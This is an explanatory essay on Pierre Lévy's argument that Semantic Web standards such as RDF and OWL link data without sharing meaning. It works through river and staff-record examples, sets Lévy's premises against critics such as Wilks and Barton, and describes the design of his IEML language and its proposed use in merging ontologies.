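# Pierre Lévy's critique of the Semantic Web and his case for a shared semantic code

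## What the Semantic Web standards do, and what semantic interoperability means

Pierre Lévy is a philosopher of collective intelligence, the ability of groups to pool and build on what their members know, especially through digital networks. He designed IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage), an artificial language in which the form of an expression is meant to determine its meaning. He argues that the Semantic Web's standards connect data but do not give machines a common code for concepts, and he proposes IEML as the missing layer.

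The Semantic Web is the programme, led by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), to publish data in forms that machines can link and reason over. A person can learn from an ordinary web page where the river Loire ends, but a program that fetches the same page gets little more than a string of characters. W3C's *Semantic Web Standards* describes the aim as a "Web of data" alongside the existing "Web of documents". *Semantic Web*, Hitzler's (2020) review of the field's first two decades, dates the field's start roughly to a 2001 *Scientific American* article that described a future in which software agents would act on data with machine-understandable descriptions.

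### One fact, one axiom, one inference

The base of the whole structure is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a data model that states facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. Suppose an English-speaking mapping agency wants to publish the fact that the Allier, in central France, flows into the Loire. In RDF the fact looks like this:

```
geo:Allier   geo:flowsInto   geo:Loire .
```

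Each of the three terms is an IRI (Internationalized Resource Identifier), which has the form of a web address and names a thing, a class or a relation. Lévy usually writes URI or URL. The prefix `geo:` stands for the opening part of all this agency's identifiers. The object of a triple can instead be a literal, such as a number, a date or a piece of text.

IRIs let people connect data from different sources. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) treats them as globally unique identifiers, so `geo:Loire` is the same term in every triple that contains it. If one draws the triples as arrows between points, `geo:Loire` is a single point with many arrows. A set of triples is an RDF graph, so anyone can combine two graphs by taking their union. A tourist board that publishes facts about `geo:Loire` therefore links them to the agency's map without having to coordinate with the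 agency.

So far there is only a list of facts. To let software reason about them, the agency needs an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Hitzler gives "mammal" and "live birth" as examples of concepts, with "mammals give live birth" as a relation between them. W3C's language for writing ontologies is OWL, the Web Ontology Language. At its core is a description logic, a part of first-order logic that its designers kept small enough for a program to settle, in principle, whether a given conclusion follows. OWL statements about classes go by the name of class axioms, and the plainest of them makes one class a subclass of another. The agency adds two lines, the second of which is such an axiom:

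```
geo:Allier   rdf:type          geo:River .
geo:River    rdfs:subClassOf   geo:Watercourse .
```

The Allier is a river, and every river is a watercourse. A reasoner, the kind of program that draws such inferences, can now add a triple that nobody entered:

```
geo:Allier   rdf:type   geo:Watercourse .
```

A user who asks for all watercourses will find the Allier among them. With thousands of classes and millions of entries, this considerably reduces labour and improves consistency.

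### What the formal semantics fixes

The standards have to specify exactly why the new triple follows, or two programs could draw different conclusions from the same data. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026) does this with interpretations. An interpretation is roughly one way the world might be, together with one way of attaching the names to it. An interpretation *I* contains a set of things and a set of properties. It maps every IRI to a thing or a property, and it gives each property *p* an extension, IEXT(*p*), the set of ordered pairs for which that property holds. The triple *s p o* is true in *I* exactly when the pair ⟨*I*(*s*), *I*(*o*)⟩ belongs to IEXT(*I*(*p*)). A graph is true when all its triples are true. One graph entails another when every interpretation that makes the first true also makes the second true.

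Two further rules apply to classes. The members of a class *c*, written ICEXT(*c*), are the things *x* for which ⟨*x*, *c*⟩ is in the extension of `rdf:type`. If ⟨*c*, *d*⟩ is in the extension of `rdfs:subClassOf`, then ICEXT(*c*) is a subset of ICEXT(*d*).

The inference about the Allier now takes three steps. Since the Allier has the type River, *I*(Allier) is in ICEXT(*I*(River)). Since River is a subclass of Watercourse, ICEXT(*I*(River)) is a subset of ICEXT(*I*(Watercourse)). So *I*(Allier) is in ICEXT(*I*(Watercourse)), which makes the new triple true. This holds for every interpretation that satisfies these rules and makes the agency's graph true, so the graph entails the triple.

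These rules come from RDF Schema, a small vocabulary for classes and properties that sits between bare RDF and OWL. OWL adds stronger rules, such as one declaring that two classes have no members in common, so that a reasoner will report a contradiction if an entry belongs to both. W3C requires every such extension to be monotonic, which means it may add to the conclusions of the layer below but may not cancel any. An extension also may not let one IRI refer to different things in different places, as the English word "bank" does. The semantics defines which inferences preserve truth, but developers decide which of them, if any, their software makes.

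### What it leaves to people

The terms in this graph could also describe bus routes. `geo:River` could stand for the class of bus routes, `geo:Watercourse` for public transport lines, `geo:Allier` and `geo:Loire` for two particular routes, and `geo:flowsInto` for the relation between a route and the one its passengers change to. The graph can be true under that reading too, and the same conclusion follows by the same steps. The axioms constrain how the terms relate to one another, but not enough to establish that `geo:River` means rivers.

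In its semantics document, W3C disclaims authority over the "social issues of how IRIs are assigned meanings in use". In the companion document on concepts, it adds that, apart from some special cases, the specification does not define what an IRI denotes. Other specifications or conventions among users may do so.

As a special case, RDF does fix the referents of certain IRIs that name datatypes, including the one for decimal numbers. A program that recognises that datatype can work out that "25.0" and "25" are the same value, and so that a triple containing one entails the same triple with the other. It can do this because a published rule maps each string of digits to a number, but there is no such rule that maps `geo:River` to rivers.

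In practice, publishers of vocabularies explain their terms in prose. A typical example is the file in which W3C defines the terms of SHACL, a language for checking whether RDF data have the expected structure. The file declares "node shape" to be a subclass of "shape", and a reasoner can use that declaration exactly as it used the one about rivers. But the file explains what a shape is in an English comment, "a collection of constraints that may be targeted for certain nodes". The formal semantics treats the comment as text attached to a term and does not constrain what the text means. A developer reads the comment and writes software accordingly.

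The semantics document is not yet a full standard. W3C (2026) announced it on 7 April as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which developers try a specification out. It can advance only once at least two independent implementations pass each test in its suite, and the earliest possible date was 5 May. On 13 August, W3C's *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026) was still discussing a proposed place to collect the implementation reports, so RDF 1.1, from 2014, was still the latest full Recommendation. W3C's *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter* gives the group until 30 April 2027. The outcome matters little for the present subject, because data that conform to version 1.1 have the same semantics under both versions. The main addition in 1.2 is that one triple can appear inside another, so a graph can record Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that it is.

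### From ontologies to knowledge graphs

Semantic Web researchers have emphasized logic more at some times than at others. Hitzler divides the field's history into three overlapping phases, in a timeline he calls subjective. Ontologies dominated the early and middle 2000s, and RDF and OWL both became W3C standards in 2004, but many of the ontologies of those years proved expensive to build and hard to maintain or reuse. From 2006, attention moved to linked data, meaning RDF graphs that include one another's IRIs and so form, in effect, one very large graph. A 2015 paper that Hitzler cites counted more than 37 billion triples in just a selection of the freely available data. The schemas behind these data tended to be shallow, which made the data harder to reuse than enthusiasts had hoped. The third phase began in 2012, when Google launched its Knowledge Graph. A knowledge graph is a body of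 data stored as entities joined by labelled relations, usually under a common schema, and Hitzler regards the term as mostly a new framing of Semantic Web ideas. The main difference is that companies build many of the best-known knowledge graphs for their own use, and control their content and schemas more tightly than anyone controls the linked data on the open web.

### Format and semantic interoperability

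Lévy's critique rests on a distinction between format interoperability, which is the ability of systems to read each other's files and data structures, and semantic interoperability, which is their ability to relate and combine each other's concepts correctly. INTLEKT's 2021 case for IEML, *IEML's Comparative Advantages*, argues that web standards such as RDF and the programming interfaces through which applications exchange data have solved the format problem. It argues that the semantic problem remains open because natural languages are many and ambiguous, cultures and disciplines divide up reality differently, and the schemes people use to classify data, from library thesauri to hashtags and column headings, are incompatible.

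Format problems still take work, even when the solution is known. GoTriple, a discovery platform for the social sciences and humanities, held its scholarly metadata in text indexes, so it could not join a federation of knowledge graphs that exchange data through RDF. Homo, Darty and Rabar (2026), in *GRAPHIA's SSH Federation*, report that their project has added a component that expresses GoTriple's content in a common RDF model without altering the platform itself. Anyone can query the result together with the other graphs that join the federation.

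The river example shows what can remain after such work. The English-speaking agency sorts watercourses by size, into rivers and streams. A French agency might also publish RDF and reuse the `geo:` identifiers for individual watercourses, but sort them by where they end. A *fleuve* reaches the sea, and a *rivière* flows into another watercourse. Both agencies would classify the Loire, the Allier and the Veules, a coastal watercourse in Normandy little more than a kilometre long.

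| Watercourse | Class in the English-language data | Class in the French data |
|---|---|---|
| Loire | `geo:River` | `eau:Fleuve` |
| Allier | `geo:River` | `eau:Rivière` |
| Veules | `geo:Stream` | `eau:Fleuve` |

Both files load into the same RDF store without error. The store has one entry for the Loire, with facts from both agencies, and a single query can draw on both. Format interoperability is complete, but neither French class corresponds to either English one, and the store contains nothing about how the two pairs are related. Under the weakest form of entailment in W3C's semantics, a graph entails a triple made up only of IRIs and literals exactly when that triple is already in the graph. RDF Schema and OWL allow more inferences, but only from axioms that somebody has supplied.

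Suppose a curator supplies one by declaring `eau:Fleuve` a subclass of `geo:River`, because a bilingual dictionary gives "river" for *fleuve*. The reasoner follows the same steps as for the Allier and concludes that the Veules, a brook that one can walk from end to end in fifteen minutes, is a river. The steps are valid, but the conclusion is false because the axiom is false. If the English-speaking agency had declared that nothing is both a river and a stream, the reasoner would at least have reported a contradiction. Without that declaration, the error goes unnoticed and can carry over into statistics drawn from the store.

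INTLEKT describes two options for a curator in this position. The curator can merge the concepts into a broader one, here "watercourse", and lose what each source recorded, or keep all four classes and accept a more complicated ontology. The opposite problem arises when two sources use different words for the same concept, and a curator who misses this ends up with duplicates.

OWL does offer a better repair than the dictionary. The curator can define a *fleuve* as a watercourse that flows into a sea, in terms the English-language data already contain:

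```
eau:Fleuve  ≡  geo:Watercourse ⊓ ∃ geo:flowsInto.geo:Sea
```

The symbol ≡ means that the two sides have the same members, ⊓ means "and", and the last part picks out whatever flows into at least one sea. If the English-speaking agency records where its watercourses end, a reasoner can now classify those that reach the sea as *fleuves*, including ones the French agency has never listed. Someone still had to know both usages and write the definition, and the search for such correspondences has become a research field of its own, called ontology matching. But no axiom can determine from the French classes alone which *fleuves* the English-speaking agency would count as streams, because those classes carry no information about size.

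## Lévy's argument that linked data do not share meaning

Curators keep meeting gaps like the one between *fleuve* and river, and Lévy blames the way the Semantic Web records concepts. He set out the argument in 2007, in *Opening the semantic space in the service of collective intelligence*. It comes to two premises and a conclusion:

1. RDF and OWL express the relations between concepts in a universal language of logic, but people write the concepts themselves as words or abbreviations from natural languages. These strings are arbitrary codes, and a machine cannot work out the concept from the characters.
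2. Ontologies reflect fields of practice and philosophical or cultural choices, so they are incompatible with one another. A more general ontology placed on top does not help, because there are several of those too, and each reflects choices of its own.
3. The Semantic Web therefore does not solve the problem of semantic interoperability, "at least not in the form of general and optimal methods".

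The last clause limits Lévy's claim to the lack of a general method, so he can accept that a skilled curator will link two particular ontologies by hand.

An invented example, not Lévy's, helps test both premises. A French company and its British subsidiary combine their staff records. The French file has a class `fr:Cadre` and the British file a class `uk:Manager`, and a bilingual dictionary may well give one word for the other. But *cadre* is an employment status that goes with qualifications and responsibility, and many French engineers hold it without supervising anyone. A British manager usually runs something or supervises somebody. Anne, an engineer in Lyon who works alone, is a *cadre* but not a manager. Tom, who runs the night shift in a Leeds warehouse, is a manager, though a French employer would probably put him in a grade below the *cadres*. Claire, the finance director in Lyon,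 is both.

### Digits and letters

Lévy supports the premise about notation by comparing words with numerals. To find a numeral's value, multiply each digit by the power of the base that matches its position, then add the results. In base ten, 407 is 4 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 7. Anyone who knows the ten digits and this rule can work out the value of a numeral that nobody has written before, and so can a machine. No such rule leads from the letters of the French word *cadre* to the employment status it names, because letters stand for sounds. The word also means a picture frame, and in English a cadre is a small core of trained soldiers or activists. A program that compared strings would match the French word with the English "cadre" and miss its overlap with "manager".

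Lévy later drew another lesson from numerals in *Semantic Computing with IEML* (2021), an essay from INTLEKT Metadata, the company he heads. Arithmetic is far easier in positional notation with a zero than in irregular systems such as Roman numerals. Lévy infers that one of two identical neural networks could work much more efficiently than the other just because its data had better labels.

The 2007 paper lists four problems with using words as names for concepts. There are thousands of languages, one word can have several meanings, several words can share a meaning, and meanings shift with context and point of view. RDF handles the first two better than Lévy acknowledges. A publisher can attach labels in any number of languages to one IRI, and because an IRI names the same thing everywhere, nobody who follows the standard can use `fr:Cadre` for a picture frame as well. The other two problems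 remain. Two publishers can unknowingly create different IRIs for one concept, and the use of a term can change over the years. Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, cites Cyc, a long-running project to build a universal store of formalized knowledge. It suffered from "predicate drift", in that its terms no longer had the meanings the coders had given them twenty years earlier.

An identifier does not have to contain a word, either. *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies* (Barton, Fabry and Ethier, 2024) uses identifiers such as `C_001`, to which a curator separately attaches the label "Cat". An opaque identifier can stay the same as knowledge about its referent changes. Wilks describes a fruit-fly gene named rutabaga. The name's exact referent changed several times within a decade as geneticists learned more about the sequences involved, but biologists went on using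 the name, and their knowledge stayed attached to it. If the name had spelled out the sequence, they would have had to rename the gene after each discovery.

An opaque identifier is as arbitrary as a French word, so Lévy's observation stands. But the meaning can come from somewhere other than the spelling. On the account that Barton and colleagues prefer, the formal meaning of a class term consists of the conditions that anything must meet to belong to the class, so far as these follow from the ontology's definitional axioms and are not mere tautologies. The British subsidiary might define its term like this:

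```
uk:Manager  ≡  org:Employee ⊓ ∃ org:supervises.org:Employee
```

A manager is an employee who supervises at least one employee. A program can work out from this definition that every manager is an employee, and could still do so if the manager class were named `uk:X93`.

The method can go no further when it reaches a term with no definition, such as `org:supervises` here, or terms that define each other in a circle, such as "chair" and "chair function" in an example from Barton and colleagues. These terms can still be read in unintended ways, just as the river terms could be read as describing bus routes. Explanations in ordinary language narrow the possibilities, but Barton and colleagues conclude that nothing removes the uncertainty completely.

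Numerals have undefined terms too. The mark 7 stands for seven by a convention as arbitrary as any French noun. But ten such conventions and one rule cover infinitely many numbers, whereas an ontology needs another convention for every term it leaves undefined. RDF already relies on rules of this sort where they exist, as it does for decimal numbers. Lévy is right that most identifiers have no comparable rule. How much that matters depends on whether there could be one for concepts in general.

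### Whether concepts have a structure to copy

Positional notation works because numbers already have a structure. Each whole number is one more than the one before, and people who count agree about the result. A few vocabularies come close to having such a structure. With "mother", "father" and a rule for chaining them, one can name any direct ancestor, and a program can compare the names.

*Cadre* is harder to build from simpler concepts. Employee, qualification, autonomy and responsibility do not determine who is a *cadre*, since two people with much the same job may differ in status because their employers apply different collective agreements.

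Wilks reports evidence on both sides. Karen Spärck Jones, an information-retrieval researcher, held that words stand for themselves and that no general scheme can recode their content. Her example was an auction catalogue's "Charles II parcel-gilt cagework cup, circa 1670". She asked what a formalism could record of that beyond the fact that the object is a cup. Wilks finds the argument powerful but suspects the example belongs to a special class. Dictionaries, translations and summaries put content into other words all the time. John Olney, who counted the words that *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* uses in its definitions, found a clear set of basic words on which all the definitions rest.

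Olney's result gives some support to the idea that a small vocabulary could generate a large one, but it does not show that the basic words behave like digits. Wilks points out that they are still words, with the usual ambiguity, whereas a digit in a numeral is unambiguous.

Lévy's own paper also leaves a gap here, because it does not show that concepts combine as digits do. It describes an early version of IEML, and Lévy writes that the reading of its nodes in natural languages "can only be conventional". He asks that the reading of a combination of symbols match the combined readings of its parts "as much as possible", and adds that this is not always possible, whereas with numerals it always is. In 2007, then, the comparison with numerals described a goal for the design of a language.

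### Different ontologies and incompatible ones

The second premise would hold even if every concept had a transparent name. Ontologies generally arrange concepts in hierarchies, so that lower concepts inherit the properties of higher ones. Lévy argues that people build these hierarchies for a particular practice or from a particular outlook. In the example, the French hierarchy serves French pay scales, and the British one may show who reports to whom.

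The usual remedy is an upper ontology, a set of very general concepts, such as object and process, under which builders of specialized ontologies place their own concepts. Lévy's examples are Cyc, led by Douglas Lenat, and SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which he credits to the engineering association IEEE. He grants that an upper ontology can organize many local ones and that its builders can translate each concept into many languages. But he objects that there are several upper ontologies, each with philosophical choices built in, so the problem of relating ontologies recurs among the upper ones. He wants a system of addresses for concepts that is independent of every ontology, can express any number of them, and lets people measure how close two ontologies are without favouring either.

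An upper ontology would help the two personnel departments only a little. A curator could reasonably file both `fr:Cadre` and `uk:Manager` under "role", but that would not settle whether Anne or Tom holds both roles. Another curator might object that *cadre* is a legal status rather than a role, and choosing between the two is the sort of philosophical choice Lévy has in mind.

Even so, "incompatible" is too strong a word for most such cases. Two ontologies contradict each other when no interpretation makes both true. The French and British files don't contradict each other, since both are true of the same company. They differ, and nobody has yet stated how they are related.

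OWL lets people state it, as the definition of a *fleuve* in the English-speaking agency's terms did. If the French file also uses `org:Employee` and `org:supervises` and records that Claire supervises her deputy, a reasoner will infer from the British definition that Claire is a manager. The same thing happens on a much larger scale in medicine. Barton and colleagues describe a general ontology for medical science that builds on an upper ontology, BFO, and underlies separate ontologies of infectious and cardiovascular diseases. Lévy's later description of ontologies as "compartmentalized" does not fit this arrangement well.

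Such connections have drawbacks. When someone adds a condition to a general term, the meaning of the terms that depend on it may change too, including terms that other people have published and reused. Barton and colleagues think that builders of connected ontologies do not yet control these changes well enough. The links are also useful only to people who accept the shared terms. In the staff records, the inference works in only one direction, because no definition based on supervision will identify the people in Leeds who would count as *cadres*.

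Lévy has accepted since at least 2008 that a community can share meanings within one "universe of discourse". But he wrote that year, in *Beyond the Semantic Web*, that communities still need to define their own universes and then find it hard to know when they are talking about the same things. INTLEKT's 2021 essay gives the example of emergency services, which have to communicate intensely during a disaster but do not share a metadata system, even within one country. Lévy still rejects a universal ontology, and even a single standard ontology for each domain, because he thinks either would impoverish what people can express.

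Responding to popular criticism of the Semantic Web rather than to Lévy, Wilks argues that if the difficulty of agreeing on ontologies were decisive, nobody could formalize science or medicine at all, with or without a Semantic Web. The history of science, he says, shows otherwise. This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement makes shared ontologies impossible. It is weaker against Lévy, who needs to show only that agreement within disciplines does not provide a general method for relating them.

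Wilks's own examples also show how incomplete the formalization can be. In one, taken from Toni Kazic's work on biological databases, an enzyme catalyses two reactions that standard theory reserves for a different class of compounds. The exception appears in the reference maps as a comment in English. This fits Wilks's view that every formalism is parasitic on natural language. He expects the Semantic Web to get its content from software that extracts facts from text. Lévy counts the connection with words as a weakness, but Wilks thinks it is the source of the meaning.

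By contrast, Declerck (2014) argues in *Why naïve semantics cannot be formalized* that most criticisms of formal languages as too strict and mechanical to capture human concepts are ill-founded. He argues that they are irrelevant in any case, because they assume that an ontology must faithfully represent reality or the way the mind represents it. On his view, which he calls instrumentalism, an ontology is meant to help people categorize, find and handle data, and to standardize how they do so. A payroll ontology is therefore adequate if everyone is paid correctly, even if it omits some of what being a *cadre* means to the French.

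Declerck's instrumentalism is a good answer to the complaint that a machine with an ontology does not really understand anything. But much of Lévy's complaint is practical. The emergency services need to combine their data, and by Declerck's standard an arrangement that prevents this has failed at something it was supposed to do. Instrumentalism does change what Lévy has to show, because a mismatch between two ontologies is then a defect only when somebody needs to use them together and linking them by hand would take too much work.

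### The charge that every word becomes a proper noun

In 2022 Lévy restated the case in terms from linguistics. INTLEKT's *IEML*, his essay on the limits of artificial intelligence, distinguishes linguistic semantics, which concerns the relations between words, from referential semantics, which concerns the relation between words and things. "Oaks are trees" relates one word to another, as a dictionary does. "That tree in the yard is an oak" refers to a particular object, and one has to look in the yard to check whether the sentence is true.

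Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Lévy holds that a proper noun such as "Tokyo" refers directly to a city without expressing a general concept. He argues that Semantic Web ontologies treat all their terms this way, giving each concept its own separate identifier "as if all words were proper nouns". In a language, by contrast, concepts are related to one another from the start. Lévy concludes that ontologies cannot connect because they have no common grammar and dictionary. He repeated the point in a keynote, INTLEKT's *Semantic Computing with IEML* (2022), where he proposed that concepts should define one another within a single language.

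The charge is hard to reconcile with what OWL does. Lévy's two sentences about oaks have the same forms as the two lines that the mapping agency added about rivers. "Oaks are trees" is a subclass axiom, and the sentence about the tree in the yard gives one individual a type. Logicians call an ontology's axioms about classes the T-Box and its facts about individuals the A-Box. Barton and colleagues worry that there may be too many ties between terms, rather than too few. They ask whether a new class for one disease could alter the meaning of every other term in a connected set of ontologies, and they narrow their definition of meaning partly to avoid that result. In *Génie logiciel et ontologies*, Maffezzini thinks computer ontologies are Saussurean if language is a system of differences and not of references, as the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held. This is nearly the opposite of Lévy's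 description.

How well the comparison with proper nouns works also depends on the word. Kripke extended his account of names to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". "Oak" is plausibly such a word, so treating it rather like a name is not obviously a mistake. *Cadre* is a better example for Lévy because it doesn't refer to a natural kind. Its meaning depends on other concepts, such as employment, qualification and collective agreement.

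A narrower version of the charge holds. Ontologies do relate words to words, but there is no dictionary that all their authors must start from. An ontology contains only the relations its author wrote or imported, and according to INTLEKT's own essay, people have to add them "mostly by hand". Someone who learns French picks up *cadre* along with its connections to *salarié* and *ingénieur*, and shares most of those connections with other speakers, while someone who opens a new OWL file starts with almost nothing.

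The essay also argues that English or French could not be that dictionary, because natural languages are ambiguous and computers cannot reliably tell which meaning a writer intends. Ambiguity no longer rules natural language out, since language models can now usually work out from context whether *cadre* means an employee or a picture frame, and people direct software agents in ordinary prose. A model's interpretation is still not guaranteed the way a numeral's value is, and two models may disagree about a borderline case.

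### What Lévy concedes to the W3C's tools

Lévy nevertheless wrote in 2007 that he was not questioning the usefulness of RDF or OWL. He called the Semantic Web's tools necessary in practice, but not sufficient, for implementing a system of concept addresses. He proposed that people write IEML expressions inside the Semantic Web's logical tags, with a multilingual dictionary providing translations. The 2022 essay likewise states that users can export IEML models to RDF, and on his blog Lévy presents IEML as fulfilling the promise of the Semantic Web.

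W3C's own documents give little reason to dispute the modest verdict of "not sufficient", since they leave the meaning of most IRIs to other specifications and to users. The disagreement is over what should supply that meaning. Lévy wants one code for everybody, while the builders of the medical ontologies rely on shared terms and axioms that a community negotiates and maintains.

Lévy proposes combining the two systems, but under the RDF semantics an IEML expression used as an identifier is as opaque as `fr:Cadre`. A standard reasoner can use any relations that someone exports as triples, but it will not derive more from the structure of the expression. Computing a concept from the form of its name, as one computes 407 from its digits, would require additional software that applies IEML's grammar and dictionary.

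## IEML as the proposed missing layer

In 2007 Lévy presented IEML as the fourth in a series of addressing systems:

| Layer | What has an address | Addressing system | When it took hold, in Lévy's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits inside a computer | Each machine's operating system | 1950s |
| 2 | Servers on the network | Internet Protocol | 1980s |
| 3 | Pages | URLs | From 1995 |
| 4 | Concepts | IEML | Proposed |

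Lévy placed the Semantic Web between the third and fourth layers, as an "intermediary logical device". In the fourth layer, a concept's record would have three parts: its IEML address, any rankings or quantities that people attach to it, and links to documents. A librarian could file a French article and a Portuguese one on the same disease under one address. Lévy later called such an address a Uniform Semantic Locator (USL), modeled on "URL".

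The fourth layer differs from the other three because nobody owns a concept such as *cadre*, whereas somebody has the authority to assign a server's number or a page's URL. A request sent to the wrong number or URL usually fails, but no error message appears if two strangers give the same concept different addresses. IEML therefore needs rules good enough to lead them both to the same address independently.

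### The first version, 2006–2007

The early language has five elements. Virtual (U) covers possibilities, problems and general types, and actual (A) covers what happens at a particular time and place. The other three are the sign (S), the being for whom it means something (B) and the thing it refers to (T). Longer expressions are ordered combinations of shorter ones:

- 5² = 25 events, each a pair of elements
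- 25² = 625 relations, each a pair of events
- 625² + 625³ = 244,531,250 ideas, each a pair or triple of relations, which Lévy rounds to 240 million
- phrases, each made of one, two or three ideas

The order of the terms in a pair changes its meaning. In *IEML: finalités et structure*, a preprint of May 2006, Lévy read virtual–actual as "act" and actual–virtual as "perceive". He put the number of possible phrases at about 10²⁵, roughly the cube of the number of ideas. The 2007 article gives 10²³, apparently by mistake.

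Nearly all these expressions were codes with no translation into a natural language. By 2007 Lévy had translated the 625 relations and just over a thousand ideas, about four in every million, into French and English. He invited translators, subject specialists and managers of existing ontologies to add more translations through a wiki. These were to give symmetrical codes symmetrical meanings, get as many concepts as possible from a few symbols and, where possible, match the combined meanings of each expression's parts. In 2006 Lévy had still presented this last requirement as a general rule.

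### The later design

In the 2022 keynote, INTLEKT announced that the language was complete after more than 25 years of work. It now had six primitives, because Lévy had added emptiness (E) to fill any role that has no content. A dictionary of about 3,000 words replaced the 244 million possible ideas, and users were to express everything else in sentences. The names and numbers of the language's units had changed more than once during development. The documentation from IEMLdev, the project's software group, describes a dictionary of about 3,500 units, which users combine into topics, facts and theories, whereas the 2022 version has only words and sentences.

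The smaller dictionary made the project far more practical. If people have to settle the readings by convention, they could agree on 3,000 but not on 244 million. However, most concepts now have to be expressed in a sentence, and someone has to decide how to write each one.

A sentence has nine grammatical roles. Lévy illustrated them in 2020 with Robert, who gives Mary a present:

| Role | Question it answers | In the example |
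|---|---|---|
| Root | What is happening? | offers |
| Initiator | Who? | Robert |
| Interactant | What? | a gift |
| Recipient | To whom? | Mary |
| Time | When? | today |
| Place | Where? | in the garden |
| Intention | To what end? | to please her |
| Manner | How? | with a smile |
| Causality | Why? | for her birthday |

A writer may leave any role except the root empty, or put a whole sentence inside a role. The 2022 grammar also has 80 inflections (for tense and gender, for example), 131 prepositions, and 29 junctions such as "and" or "because". IEML itself expresses only general categories, so numbers, proper names such as "Robert" and "Mary", and other data go into angle brackets as references.

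### One paradigm, step by step

Linguists use "paradigm" for a group of words that can replace one another in a sentence, such as the names of colours. The words "red" and "blue" are not similar in spelling, but according to *IEML Grammar*, all the colour words in IEML have the same structure. An IEML paradigm is a table of related concepts that one formula generates, and each word in the dictionary belongs to exactly one of 120 such tables.

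A word has three roles of its own, which Lévy calls substance, attribute and mode. He begins by putting sign, being and thing in turn into the first two roles and emptiness into the third. This yields nine concepts, each with a lower-case letter as shorthand:

| Substance | Attribute: sign | Attribute: being | Attribute: thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | reflection (s) | language (b) | memory (t) |
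| Being | society (k) | emotion (m) | world (n) |
| Thing | truth (d) | life (f) | space (l) |

Lévy explains memory as signs engraved in things and truth as things registered in a sign, so the two concepts combine the same elements in the opposite order.

Six more letters come from crossing virtual and actual with sign, being and thing. They stand for know (y), want (o), can (e), communicate (u), commit (a) and do (i). The paradigm of human development crosses the nine concepts with these six:

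```
(s + b + t + k + m + n + d + f + l) × (y + o + e + u + a + i) × E
```

The plus signs separate alternatives, and the multiplication signs separate the three roles. The formula expands as brackets do in school algebra, into 9 × 6 = 54 expressions, one for each cell of a table. An editor who keeps only *a* in the second bracket gets the column for commitment, which Lévy reads as nine basic social roles:

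| Substance | Social role |
|---|---|
| reflection (s) | interpreter |
| language (b) | storyteller |
| memory (t) | scribe |
| society (k) | chief |
| emotion (m) | parent |
| world (n) | judge |
| truth (d) | researcher |
| life (f) | healer |
| space (l) | guardian |

A program can work out from IEML's codes alone that the scribe and the healer belong to the same column, and that the scribe is to memory as the healer is to life. Somebody would have to state those relations in axioms if the identifiers were opaque. This advantage is the best support for Lévy's claim that IEML's form carries meaning.

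But neither a program nor a person could derive "scribe" from "memory" and "commitment" without looking it up. An archivist or a witness would fit just as well, and "emotion" with "commitment" could mean a lover as easily as a parent. Lévy's *Reading Instructions for Tables* explains that letters inside a concept "represent mainly a position in a symmetry structure". In IEMLdev, for example, the expressions for "to go up" and "to go down" differ only in one letter, *s* in the first and *d* in the second. On their own, these letters mean reflection and truth, neither of which has any obvious connection with height.

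IEMLdev infers from such cases that a program can measure how close two meanings are by counting the changes between their codes. Going up and going down are close in that both are vertical movements, but an analyst searching for rising prices will not want falling prices as the nearest match.

Lévy also thinks that IEML expressions form a non-commutative ring, an algebraic structure in which the order of multiplication can affect the result. In 2022 he referred to a proof for words but called the claim a conjecture for sentences. Such a proof would show that programs can manipulate the expressions consistently, but not whether the expressions are interpreted correctly.

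### How two ontologies would merge

An IEML author can also write a formula that generates sentences by keeping some roles constant and varying others. In Lévy's example of a mental health ontology, the formula keeps "symptoms related to perception" constant and varies the perception problem and the sense affected, which generates the whole table of symptoms. Functions also create relations between expressions. One function links expressions as contraries wherever they meet a grammatical condition, so "to the right" becomes the contrary of "to the left" without anyone entering that pair.

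In the procedure INTLEKT described in 2021, a curator merges two such ontologies by adding their expressions together. Identical expressions become one node, and the rest remain separate. The functions of the first ontology then apply to the concepts of the second, which may create links that neither author entered. The curator writes further functions to bridge any remaining gaps, so INTLEKT calls the process "semi-automatic". Because IEML exports to RDF, ordinary Semantic Web tools can store and query the result.

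Suppose a coder at one of the two mapping agencies defines *fleuve* in IEML as a watercourse that flows into a sea, and a coder at the other defines "stream" as a small watercourse (both given here in English). The two expressions have the same root word, so a function can group them even if nobody had noticed that they were related. It cannot determine which *fleuves* are streams, because that requires data about size. OWL definitions built on `geo:Watercourse` would achieve as much. The advantage of IEML is that the coders would already share a word for watercourse, whereas two people writing OWL definitions have to find and adopt each other's terms.

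Coders who share a dictionary can also make the same mistake. If both choose the nearest available word for "river", `geo:River` and `eau:Fleuve` will receive the same code, and the merge will combine them into one concept. The curator who relied on a bilingual dictionary made an only slightly smaller error by declaring every *fleuve* a river.

A common code could still save a lot of work. Relating a hundred ontologies in pairs might take 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 alignments, but only a hundred translations if each is translated into a common code. Any hub, including an upper ontology, would save the same work. The case for IEML in particular depends on whether it is more neutral than other hubs and whether different people translate into it consistently.

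### A language or another ontology

Lévy defends IEML's neutrality by describing it as a language that can express any ontology, not a universal ontology like Cyc. The distinction is valid, though limited. People who adopt an ontology accept its assertions, but two agencies could publish contradictory classifications in IEML, just as two people can disagree in English. The agencies would have to agree on the words and grammar but not on each other's axioms.

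People still have to agree on what IEML's words mean, and that agreement depends on ordinary language. Lévy himself said in 2007 that the readings of ideas and phrases are conventions, but that once people have fixed the readings of ideas, a program can generate the readings of longer texts. IEMLdev maintains a database of English and French translations and comments, and gives it a "normative purpose" in interpreting IEML expressions. A coder who wants to know what a word means reads the translation, much as a developer reads W3C's English comment on a SHACL term.

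In *Le langage du Web du symbolique à l’allégorique*, Szoniecky (2011) illustrates a general point about symbolic languages with the ancient Greek *sumbolon*, a piece of clay that two parties broke in half when they made a contract. The matching halves proved that there was an agreement but did not record its terms. Similarly, a valid IEML expression shows that its writer followed the grammar, but whether two writers understand it the same way depends on the glosses and on how people use them.

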